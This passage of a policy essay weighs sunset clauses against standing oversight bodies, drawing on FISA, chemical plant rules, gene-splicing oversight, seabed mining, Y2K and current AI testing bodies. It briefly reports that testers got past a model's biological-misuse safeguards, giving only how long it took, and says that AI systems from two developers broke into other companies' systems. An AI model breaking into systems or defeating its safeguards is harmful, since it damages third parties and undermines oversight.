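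Congress extended the two remaining provisions, and a related power from 2004, several times between 2009 and 2011. One of the provisions, Section 215, let the FBI obtain business records. Since 2006 the government had secretly used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, and many of the members who voted for the extensions didn't know. They and the public found out in June 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked the details.

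The next deadline, in June 2015, had a much greater effect. The powers lapsed for a day, and Congress then passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection. Without a deadline, supporters of the programme could have blocked any change.

In February 2020 a US federal privacy board reported on the smaller phone records programme that had replaced the National Security Agency's bulk collection. Over four years the programme had cost about $100 million and had only twice given the FBI information it didn't already have. The agency had already shut it down. The three surveillance powers subject to the sunset clause lapsed that March while the House and Senate were still arguing over another renewal. The renewal failed in May after President Trump threatened a veto.

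The deadlines worked only when members knew how the powers had been used, as they did in 2015 and 2020. A sunset clause on a rule about frontier AI models will therefore achieve little if only the companies have the evidence about those models.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. The main dispute is whether officials should need a warrant to search that data for Americans' messages. In 2024 a warrant requirement failed in the House on a 212–212 tie, and Congress renewed the law for only two years. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026) describes how supporters of a warrant rule held out in April 2026 until Congress settled for a ten-day extension. Guariglia works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that campaigns for the rule.

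Section 702 lapsed on 12 June after members of both parties rejected another short extension (ABC News, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026). The lapse didn't stop the surveillance, which the government says contributes to over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. A court authorises the surveillance for a year at a time, and the law allows it to continue until the current authorisation ends (McDaniel, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, 2026). The court last approved it in March (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

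Congress therefore had about nine months to argue without losing the programme. In July, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found that Congress was in no hurry to use that time. A grace period makes a lapse less dangerous, but it also removes much of the pressure to decide.

In November, supporters of the warrantless surveillance programme tried to put an extension into Congress's annual defence bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) points out that the incoming Democratic majority would be likely to reform the programme. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were among those who wanted to renew it before the new Congress began. Members can't vote separately on an extension inside a large defence bill, so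 this kind of renewal avoids most of the review that the expiry date was meant to bring.

### Two rules that most members wanted

From 2007, rules known as CFATS required American chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from to assess their risks and follow a security plan. The rules covered more than 3,000 facilities, and Congress renewed them four times. The 2020 renewal became law the night before the deadline. ILTA, a trade association for companies that store liquids in bulk, credited its own two-year lobbying effort. It had also fought off attempts to extend the rules beyond terrorism.

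In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to renew the chemical facility security rules again. Senator Rand Paul, who questioned their value, blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the rules lapsed that week. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reports that roughly 100 inspectors moved to a voluntary programme. *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*, a notice from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency that enforced the rules, says the agency can no longer inspect plants or require them to report their chemicals. The plants also lost the ability to check staff against the FBI's terrorist database, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Congress Must Act*.

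The regulated industry wanted its rules back. The chemical safety company 3E reported that members of Congress tried to revive them through the defence bill, but more than three years later they still appear not to be in force. Congress never decided whether the rules were needed. No terrorist attack on a plant has followed the lapse, but such attacks were very rare before it too, so their absence doesn't show that the rules were unnecessary.

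Paul is also an obstacle to renewing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share information about cyber threats with one another or the government. It expired on 30 September 2025 after ten years. Congress revived it six weeks later, let it lapse again for a few days at the end of January 2026, then extended it first to September and later to 11 December.

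None of these extensions came from a review. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* reports that the February renewal only changed the date in the statute. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that Paul will accept a long-term renewal only with an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to remove posts. The amendment concerns a different subject, but Paul can insist on it because, under a sunset clause, delay helps whoever wants the law to end.

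The law does need revision. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that it would benefit from new definitions for AI, for example to cover distillation attacks, in which a rival uses a model's answers to train a copy. He wants a medium-term renewal to give Congress time to make such changes. The 35 business groups that wrote to Congress in November want a ten-year renewal, arguing that AI now finds and exploits software flaws so fast that defenders need legal certainty (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House included a ten-year renewal in its defence bill, but the Senate did not.

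The lapses seem to have done limited damage. Daniel had not seen "too much change" in how much companies shared, though the lapses may have put off some new organisations. *After the sunset*, a study of temporary legislation, offers a reason: a law can keep shaping behaviour after it expires, including behaviour that never depended on enforcement. Companies that have set up a sharing system or built a fence don't scrap it as soon as the law expires. This effect would be weaker for expensive AI safeguards, such as extra monitoring that slows every training run, because a company saves money as soon as it turns them off.

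Laws that lapse get more attention than laws that Congress renews on time, which makes lapses seem more common than they are. For example, Congress has renewed the terrorism insurance backstop four times, changing its terms in the process.

### Sunset reviews in the states

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about 35 states followed within five years. Most of these laws set expiry dates for agencies, such as the boards that license barbers. About a dozen states later repealed or suspended their laws because reviews took a lot of time and closed few agencies. Texas kept its system, in which a commission of legislators with its own staff reviews each agency about every twelve years.

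In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, the economist Ryan Quandt summarises a 2025 journal article written with Jones. Quandt reports that sunset dates for agencies are associated with the most consistent economic gains, although these vary a lot between states. Expiry dates for individual rules can also help, but only if legislators examine the rules seriously and a rule lapses when nobody acts. Otherwise the dates become "symbolic deadlines".

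Higher economic growth under sunset clauses would support using them for ordinary regulation more than for rules against rare catastrophes. Growth improves when a state drops a pointless licence, but it would also improve slightly if the state dropped a sensible precaution against an event that hasn't happened yet.

At the end of President Trump's first term, the federal health department adopted a regulation that attached expiry dates to most of its rules (Broughel, *A Sensible Sunset Review Process for Kansas*). Critics thought the department would lack the staff to review thousands of rules in time, so many would expire by default. The next administration withdrew the regulation in 2022, before it took effect.

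### A ban that extends itself

About 2.8 million square kilometres of the Central Arctic Ocean lie outside any country's control. Ice used to cover this area all year, and nobody has ever fished there commercially. As the ice retreated, governments remembered the central Bering Sea, where fleets from several countries had caught so much pollock in the 1980s that the stock collapsed. Governments signed a treaty to protect the pollock in 1994, after the collapse, and the fish have not recovered.

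In 2018 nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States, signed an agreement with the European Union not to let their ships fish commercially in the central Arctic until they have the science and the rules to manage it. The agreement took effect in June 2021 for an initial 16 years, after which it renews for five years at a time unless a party formally objects. The parties run a joint research programme, meet at least every two years, and consider whether to start negotiating a permanent system for managing the fish.

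One objection prevents the extension, so the agreement is as easy to block as a bill in the Senate. But a government that wanted the ban to end would have to object openly and in advance, while a senator who wants a law to expire only has to delay its renewal.

The agreement was easy to reach because no company was making money from fishing there. Fleets gave up only a possible future business, while a collapse of the stock might be permanent. Most frontier AI is different because companies already earn billions from it. The closest match is a practice that developers haven't yet adopted, such as full recursive self-improvement. A ban on that could renew automatically until research showed how to do it safely, but developers already use AI for much of their research, so opposition to a ban would grow every month.

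### Expiry dates and reviews in AI law

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. An attempt to shorten the ban to five years failed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

The idea returned in June 2026 in the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would bar state laws on the development of AI models for three years and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The bar would end after three years "unless reauthorized", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would not affect laws of general application or rules on how people use finished products, such as companion chatbots, but it could displace the three state laws on frontier developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan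 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

If the computing used for training keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, the largest models at the end of the three-year bar would use 64 to 125 times as much as those at the start. The bar would also remove the evidence Congress needs to judge, in 2029 or 2030, whether state laws are useful. With those laws suspended, nobody could compare how developers behave under them with how developers behave elsewhere.

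Still, expiry is the better default for a federal limit on state powers, because states get those powers back if Congress does nothing. Companies that wanted an extension would have to win the votes for it, and they are far better organised to do that than the public is to win a repeal.

The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which relies on review to check its emergency power over dangerous models. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a developer can demand a quick hearing where the Commerce Secretary must justify the order. Congress receives a copy of each order, and twice a year it gets a report on how the Secretary uses the power. These requirements should produce better evidence than an expiry date alone.

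#### The case for making AI rules expire

The law scholars Gregory Dickinson and Kevin Frazier argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025) that if legislators insist on passing AI statutes, they should make them temporary. They think lawmakers are much more likely to go wrong by rushing than by waiting, and that mistakes last because companies and officials adapt to whatever rule exists. One of their examples is California's flammability standard for furniture, which the state adopted in 1975 and didn't replace until 2013. Manufacturers met it by adding flame retardants that turned out to be potentially toxic, and the standard spread across the country because California is such a large market.

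They recommend using three tools together. A sunset clause makes a rule "earn renewal with evidence". A sunrise clause delays a rule until the government has the tests and staff to enforce it, much like the mechanism the EU rejected for its high-risk rules. For a retrospective review, the statute names in advance who will judge the rule, by what measures, and which findings will lead to its revision or repeal.

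The furniture standard is a good argument for expiry, because the mistake lasted 38 years. The claim about evidence is weaker. In the American cases, a rule needed votes to survive, and the chemical rules expired despite a 409–1 majority in one chamber. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that politicians will do the work that temporary laws require, because voters reward visible action. They would mostly rely on courts to hold companies liable for harm. Liability suits cases such as defamation by a chatbot or a crash caused by a faulty robot, but courts can award damages only after the harm has happened, and no award would make up for a pandemic.

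Congress would also have to find time for each renewal. Committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If a dozen AI laws each expired after three years, Congress would face four renewals a year on average.

#### Europe's review clauses

The EU's AI Act mostly stays in force while officials review it. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025) compares it with seven other EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024, using 14 criteria for adaptability. It concludes that the laws include ways to detect change but lack ways to respond to it. About three-quarters require officials to collect data on the law's effects, but six of the eight contain phrases such as "where appropriate" that make reviews or changes optional. Only the European Commission can start a revision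 of any of the eight.

Under the AI Act, the Commission reviews the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year and the governance system every four years. The Act lists events that might justify a change, including technological breakthroughs, but provides only that the Commission "may" then propose one. Schrepel would let national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups trigger a review once a set threshold is met.

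Schrepel's criticism that the Commission can add high-risk uses to the list but can't remove them seems to be mistaken. Article 7 of the final Act allows removal if a use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it doesn't lower the overall level of protection. The Commission's power to make such changes, and to move the computing threshold, also has an Arctic-style default, lasting five years from August 2024 and then renewing for another five unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

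The EU revised the Act in 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties, but it did so because technical standards were late, not because a scheduled review had found a problem. This suggests that the EU can respond quickly when companies are about to face a burden, but it is less clear that it would respond as quickly to evidence that a rule was too weak. California's yearly review of its definitions is also limited, because the officials can only make recommendations.

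### Expiry or continuation?

Whether a rule should expire by default depends mainly on which mistake is worse, keeping a needless rule or losing a needed one by accident. Suppose lawmakers think a rule has an even chance of proving needless. A needless rule wastes 1 a year, and a needed one has a net benefit of 4 a year. If an expiry date raises the chance that Congress removes a needless rule from 10% to 60%, it saves 0.25 a year on average (50% × 50% × 1). But if Congress also lets a needed rule lapse by accident 20% of the time, the average loss is 0.4 a year (50% × 20% × 4), so the rule should continue by default. Expiry is better only if accidental lapses happen less than 12.5% of the time, or if a needed rule is worth much less. With a net benefit of 1 instead of 4, the average loss is only 0.1 a year.

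Continuation therefore suits inexpensive rules that guard against irreversible harm. Safeguards against AI-assisted biological weapons fit this description as long as their cost stays moderate. So does incident reporting, which also provides the evidence for reviewing the other rules.

Sunset clauses suit powers that officials could abuse, such as the power to shut down a model, and burdensome rules based on a disputed forecast, such as requiring a licence for every release. Officials who want to keep a power have a reason to show how well it worked, and the 2015 reform of phone surveillance suggests that a deadline can overcome a strong agency's resistance. Orders already in force should outlast the power for a fixed period, as court approvals do under Section 702, so that developers can't release a dangerous model as soon as the power lapses.

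Congress could reduce the danger of expiry by guaranteeing a renewal bill a vote in both chambers before the deadline, with limits on debate and unrelated amendments. Paul could not then have ended the chemical rules alone. A statute could also require an independent assessment at least six months before the vote, with access to companies' confidential data. The auditors who uncovered the FBI's misuse of national security letters had that kind of access, and Congress would have had better reasons for its 2006 decision if it had ordered their audit first.

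## What does a standing body do while nothing happens?

An independent assessment before a renewal vote needs people who already understand the subject. A legislature can hire them for each review or keep them permanently in a standing body. If it keeps them, it pays their salaries even in years when nothing happens, and the feared event may never come.

### Work for the quiet years

A standing body can notice that a risk is changing. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a 2026 brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, gives the example of AI's rapidly growing demand for electricity. A few informed analysts could have predicted it years ahead, but the federal government had neither the staff nor the mandate to do so.

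A standing body can also keep experts on staff. Testing a frontier model takes specialists whom AI companies pay far more than governments do, and an agency can't recruit a team of them in the week of a crisis. A standing body can change rules in small steps, too. Congress has to pass a new law to change a threshold in a statute, whereas a committee that meets every few months can loosen one requirement, see what happens, and then restore it or loosen another.

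Finally, a standing body can rehearse for emergencies. Astronomers had practised impact warnings for years before they had to issue one for the asteroid 2024 YR4. In October 2016 about 950 people in Britain, from ministers to local officials, acted out a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. They learned that the country's plans could not meet the extreme demands of such a pandemic.

### How standing bodies decay

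By June 2020, months into the COVID-19 pandemic, the British government had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations from Exercise Cygnus, partly because it had moved staff to planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. Staff preparing for something that may never happen are an obvious choice when a government needs people for more immediate work.

Budgets shrink for the same reason. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on new technologies for about two decades. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped paying for it, and the office closed, although Congress never repealed the law that created it.

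An industry can also capture the body that oversees it. Companies usually know most about the risk, attend every meeting and hire the body's former staff, while the public rarely attends. The US Minerals Management Service inspected offshore oil rigs and collected the government's royalties from them. In 2008 an inspector general found that some of its royalty staff had accepted gifts from oil companies. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 workers in 2010, the government split up the agency.

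When nothing happens, it is hard to see that a standing body's monitoring has got worse. In the worked example, if neglect lowers the share of real events that the trigger catches from 90% to 60%, the standby rule's average cost rises from 2.18 to 3.35, which is more than the cost of preparing at once. But in 95 cases out of 100 the event never comes, so nobody discovers the neglect.

### The committee that relaxed its own rules

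In 1973 biologists worked out how to splice genes from one organism into the DNA of another and grow the result in bacteria. The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some biologists worried that a laboratory strain carrying, for instance, genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread among people.

In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other spliced in DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers everywhere complied. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and that October it created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee.

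About 150 people, mostly biologists with a few lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. NIH turned this principle into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice up to sealed rooms like those used for the deadliest viruses. Riskier work also required weakened bacteria, which were graded in three levels. At the middle level, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million could pass on the spliced DNA outside the laboratory. The guidelines banned some experiments, including the deliberate release of altered organisms.

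NIH could withdraw grants from anyone who broke the rules. Companies that took no NIH money followed them voluntarily.

#### How the rules came down

The relaxation began with evidence about the specific danger people feared. In June 1977 infectious disease specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, would not become an epidemic germ. NIH scientists also spliced the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and exposed mice to the bacteria, which almost never infected them.

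In December 1978 NIH adopted a procedure for further changes. It published each proposal for comment, the committee debated it in open session, and the NIH director could approve it only after finding that it posed "no significant risk to health or the environment". The health secretary, Joseph Califano, also insisted that the committee include more members from outside the field.

NIH then loosened the rules in stages. From January 1980 researchers could do most K-12 experiments at the lowest level of containment, and NIH later exempted many of them. In 1981 two biologists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed making all the guidelines voluntary. After public comment the committee kept them binding, but in 1982 it loosened them further.

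People who call this a success point out that the pause lasted less than a year for most work, that no one is known to have fallen ill from a gene-spliced organism, and that American regulators approved human insulin made in bacteria as early as 1982. Congress considered several bills on gene splicing in the late 1970s and passed none. If Congress had written the 1976 precautions into a statute, biologists would have needed a new act each time they wanted to relax them.

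Critics think the committee asked too narrow a question. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argues that scientists defined the problem as laboratory accidents, which left out biological weapons and the control of a new industry. She also argues that the rules were loosened as commercial and international competition grew. Many of the committee's members also worked in the field it was deregulating. The evidence had gaps too. The biologists Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected in 1979 that some forms of the spliced polyoma DNA did infect mice, and that work on one virus and one strain could not settle the general question.

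The committee relied on tests of the feared mechanism as well as on years without an accident, and it relaxed the rules most where those tests were best. The critics are right that the evidence covered K-12 much better than other organisms, and that years without an accident prove little by themselves.

#### A second career and an end

As the original fear faded, the committee spent most of its later years reviewing trials of gene therapy, in which doctors insert genes into patients. In the late 1990s NIH took away its power to approve trials, leaving approval to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1999 an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. When NIH then asked researchers about trials using the same type of virus, they reported 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which they had previously disclosed to NIH. The committee had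 the experts and the mandate to spot a pattern, but it hadn't received most of the reports.

In 2019 NIH ended the committee's reviews of individual trials, which by then largely duplicated the FDA's, and replaced the committee with a panel that advises on new biotechnologies in general.

AI is harder to regulate this way. K-12 is the same strain from year to year, so a 1977 finding about it was still useful in 1980, whereas a finding about a frontier model may not apply to its successor a few months later. NIH also controlled the funding of the people it regulated, while AI companies have their own money. The procedure transfers better than the evidence, since an agency could publish each proposed relaxation of its rules, require a finding of no significant risk and vote on the proposal in public.

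### Thirty years of preparing to mine the seabed

Potato-sized lumps containing manganese, nickel, cobalt and copper lie on the ocean floor, several kilometres down. In the 1970s companies expected to start collecting them soon. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond national waters belongs to humanity in common, and since 1994 the International Seabed Authority has been responsible for organising mining there and protecting the marine environment from it.

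Low metal prices and technical difficulties kept the miners away. The authority meanwhile adopted rules for exploration, signed about 30 exploration contracts and collected data from the contractors on life on the seabed, much of it new to science. It did not finish the rules for commercial mining.

Industrial countries feared that other members would block mining by never writing the rules, so a 1994 agreement contains a provision now known as the two-year rule. A country whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can ask for the rules, and the authority's 36-member Council must then complete them within two years. If the Council misses that deadline, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" an application. Lawyers disagree about whether those words oblige the Council to approve the application or only to decide on it.

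Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, invoked the rule in June 2021. It sponsors a subsidiary of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company. The two years ran out on 9 July 2023 before the regulations were finished. The Council set a new target of 2025, which it also missed.

The company turned to the American government before the meaning of the two-year rule was settled. The United States never joined the convention and has had its own deep-sea mining law since 1980. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits, and the company applied five days later. In January 2026 the US ocean agency, NOAA, began letting companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. The authority entered 2026 with its mining rules still under negotiation, nearly 40 countries calling for a ban or a pause, and a leading contractor trying to mine without the authority's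 approval.

Opponents of mining gained from the delay, since no company had begun commercial mining in the international seabed by then and scientists had learned a good deal about what it might destroy. Those who wanted mining to start in an orderly way gained less from the thirty years. The deadline made governments negotiate harder after 2021 but did not get them to agree, and it favoured the applicant because an application could be approved once it passed. A licensing law for AI would favour the company in the same way if a model could go on sale whenever the regulator failed to decide in time. If a missed deadline meant refusal, the regulator's slowness would hurt the company instead.

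The authority is also an example of regulatory capture, or at least of suspected capture. It is supposed to protect the seabed, but its revenue would grow with mining. In 2022 the New York Times reported that the authority had shared data on valuable sites with the company that became The Metals Company. The authority denied wrongdoing, but critics already thought its leaders were too close to mining firms.

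### The bodies that watch AI

Governments and the United Nations have set up six notable bodies for AI since 2023. They differ most in what they can make a company do and in how easily someone could close them.

| Body | Job | Access to models | Power to act | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models, studies safeguards | By agreement with companies | None, it advises ministers | Ministers, without a new law |
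| US testing centre (formerly CAISI) | Tests models, helps write voluntary standards | By agreement with companies | None of its own | The administration, without a new law |
| EU AI Office | Enforces the AI Act on general-purpose models | Can demand documents and access | Can restrict models and fine companies | EU legislators would have to remove its powers |
| EU scientific panel | Advises the AI Office | Through the European Commission | Can issue alerts | EU legislators |
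| UN scientific panel | Summarises research every year | None of its own | None | The UN General Assembly |
| US Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates federal AI policy | Not announced | Not announced | The president |

#### Britain, the EU and the UN

The British institute grew out of a task force that the government created in 2023 with £100 million. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 frontier models, and it gives away its testing software. Repeated testing lets it track change over time. In one comparison, its experts got past the safeguards against biological misuse on two models released six months apart, but the earlier model took them about ten minutes and the later one more than seven hours. The institute depends on companies' goodwill for access, which gives it a reason not to offend them. No statute protects its funding from a minister who wants to spend the money on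 something else.

The EU AI Office has legal powers that the British institute lacks. It organised the drafting of a code of practice that shows developers how to comply with the AI Act. The code was published in July 2025, and most leading developers signed it, though Meta refused. Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through the office, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on the most capable models.

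The EU AI Office's scientific panel, of up to 60 independent experts, can send the office a "qualified alert", which must give reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then test the model or demand information, but it doesn't have to. The panel should help the Commission find dangerous models below the computing threshold, since its experts are more likely to notice one than officials alone. But the panel's independence depends on whom the Commission appoints to it.

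The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel in August 2025 and appointed 40 members the following February, with the United States voting against. The panel is to publish a yearly summary of the evidence without recommending policies, starting with a report for a meeting in Geneva in July 2026. It can't inspect AI models, but no single government can close it, and governments that distrust American or European regulators may accept its description of the facts.

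#### The American centre

NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, which began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, describes its job as being industry's main contact in the US government for testing, under voluntary agreements. Its best-known public work compared Chinese models with American ones. It published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026, and found serious security weaknesses in them.

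In June 2026, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of models but to keep testing them internally, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites Wall Street Journal reporting. A week earlier, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which gave national security agencies the job of testing how well AI models can hack. Developers may volunteer their models for up to 30 days before release.

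It makes sense to keep a test of hacking ability secret, since a detailed report could help attackers choose a tool, but the new arrangement makes errors harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation proposes federally funded research centres as outside assessors, because they already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, accepted the NSA's role but asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* called the order to the centre censorship.

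The centre also lost its director, Chris Fall, who resigned in July, three months after taking over, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Commerce Department called the appointment temporary and expected to name a successor within weeks. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three senior officials would leave the centre for the White House.

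By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it still had no permanent director or published research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

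The government's strongest action against a frontier model in 2026 came from outside the centre. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and to keep foreign nationals from using them, because he feared that foreign intelligence services would use them for cyberattacks. Anthropic switched off access to both (Global Government Forum, *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*, 2026). By 1 July the department was lifting the controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026). An administration can evidently stop a model within days under general export powers. The centre lacks such powers, but that therefore matters less than whether its findings reach the people who have them.

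That is doubtful at present. In June the White House was divided over AI. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Cairncross's head of policy was also about to leave (Axios, *Inside the White House's AI power center*, 2026). Officials settled the details of the voluntary hacking tests in early August, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI had broken into other companies' systems. The officials did not immediately explain the measures or how they would report results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had still not published the framework.

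#### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a new task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. It is meant to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI, consult companies, consumers and religious organisations, and report to Trump and the White House chief of staff (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

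Trump did not say what powers the force would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted the next day. Among its members, the trade commission can investigate companies, and the Pentagon has influence as a large customer. A group that senior could settle the dispute between the Treasury and the cyber director and act quickly in an emergency. But its members all have other full-time jobs, and the president can dissolve the group or lose interest in it. It resembles a crisis committee more than a permanently staffed service, and it would still need someone else to test the models.

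### Protecting the watchers

Of the six, the EU AI Office has the strongest legal basis and the British institute probably has the most testing experience, but no body yet has both. Evaluators embedded in companies would improve access for any of the six, and California's advisers want the state to have powers that the federal centre lacks.

Even before the events of June, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the president, wanted the centre's mission to survive political turnover. In its March brief, it asked Congress to authorise the centre in law and fund it better. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger version with its own secure computing.

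A founding statute would make it harder for a White House to silence or absorb the centre, particularly if the statute required the centre to publish its findings, with sensitive details removed, and to report the results of regular drills. Congress could then see whether the centre was still doing its job in a year without a crisis. A statute alone would not be enough, because Congress cut off the Office of Technology Assessment's money even though that office had one. Multi-year funding would give the centre some protection against such a cut, although a later Congress could still take the money back.

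## If the event never comes, was the preparation wasted?

Anyone defending a standing body's budget after ten quiet years has to explain what the money bought. The absence of a disaster doesn't answer that question, because the preparation may have prevented one, the danger may never have been real, or the danger may be real but not have caused a disaster yet.

### How to tell them apart

Suppose a town builds a flood wall and stays dry for ten years. If the river left a line of mud halfway up the wall, the wall kept the water out. If surveyors find that the river could never rise that far, the town didn't need the wall. But if the town floods only after a storm that comes once in fifty years on average, it had an 82% chance of ten dry years with or without a wall, and it has learned little from them.

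Most preparations leave no evidence of whether they were needed. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a software fault is serious, and pays for repairs that are certain to remove it. Nothing will go wrong whether or not the fault was serious, so the lack of trouble should leave the government's estimate at 50%. It can learn more from a country that made no repairs. If a serious fault would have caused trouble there 80% of the time, and there was no trouble, the chance that the fault was serious falls to about 17%. If the government's repairs also protected that country, cutting the 80% to 40%, the chance falls only to about 38%.

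If a danger hasn't come up yet, comparing a prepared country with an unprepared neighbour can't show whether the danger is real, since both may have been lucky. People then have to study the danger itself. Before American biologists relaxed their rules, for example, they tested whether gene-spliced bacteria could infect mice. Near misses also help, because they show how an accident would start.

### The year 2000 problem

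From the 1960s, programmers saved scarce computer memory by storing years as two digits. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1960 subtracted 60 from 99 in 1999 and got 39, but in 2000 it would subtract 60 from 00. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalls a 1992 case in which a 104-year-old American woman was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88". Nobody knew how many power stations, telephone exchanges and hospital machines had the same flaw, or whether their failures would spread.

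The year 2000 was certain to arrive on a known day, which gave companies time to plan, as the Australian Treasury pointed out in The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. Its arrival mostly rules out the explanation that the danger hadn't come up yet, which makes Y2K an unusually good case for comparing the other two explanations.

Nobody kept proper accounts of what Y2K preparation cost. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) cites an official estimate of about $100 billion for the United States and a journalist's estimate of $500 billion for the world. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts with United Nations backing, put private spending worldwide at $200 billion. According to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), the share of critical US federal systems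 that were ready for the date change rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% in December 1999.

#### What engineers found, and what they missed

Testers found serious faults before 1 January 2000. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to that date, and the reactor shut down. Britain's defence ministry discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. When Chrysler moved the clocks forward at a car plant in 1997, the security system let nobody in or out.

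The small chips that control machinery had caused the most alarm, but faults in them were much rarer. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 of them used dates, and about three had a fault. Forecasts of the failure rate for such chips fell from 2–3% in early 1999 to 0.001% by the end of the year, according to the Senate committee.

Hundreds of Y2K failures still occurred after midnight, most of them minor. A faulty repair stopped an American spy satellite system for two and a half hours, and the system took days to recover fully. Warning systems for dangerous winds failed at eight American sites for about two hours, which could have affected flights in severe weather, according to GAO. In this one case, the danger was real but did not arise that night.

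The worst known failure lasted longer. Software used in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusually high number of babies with the condition.

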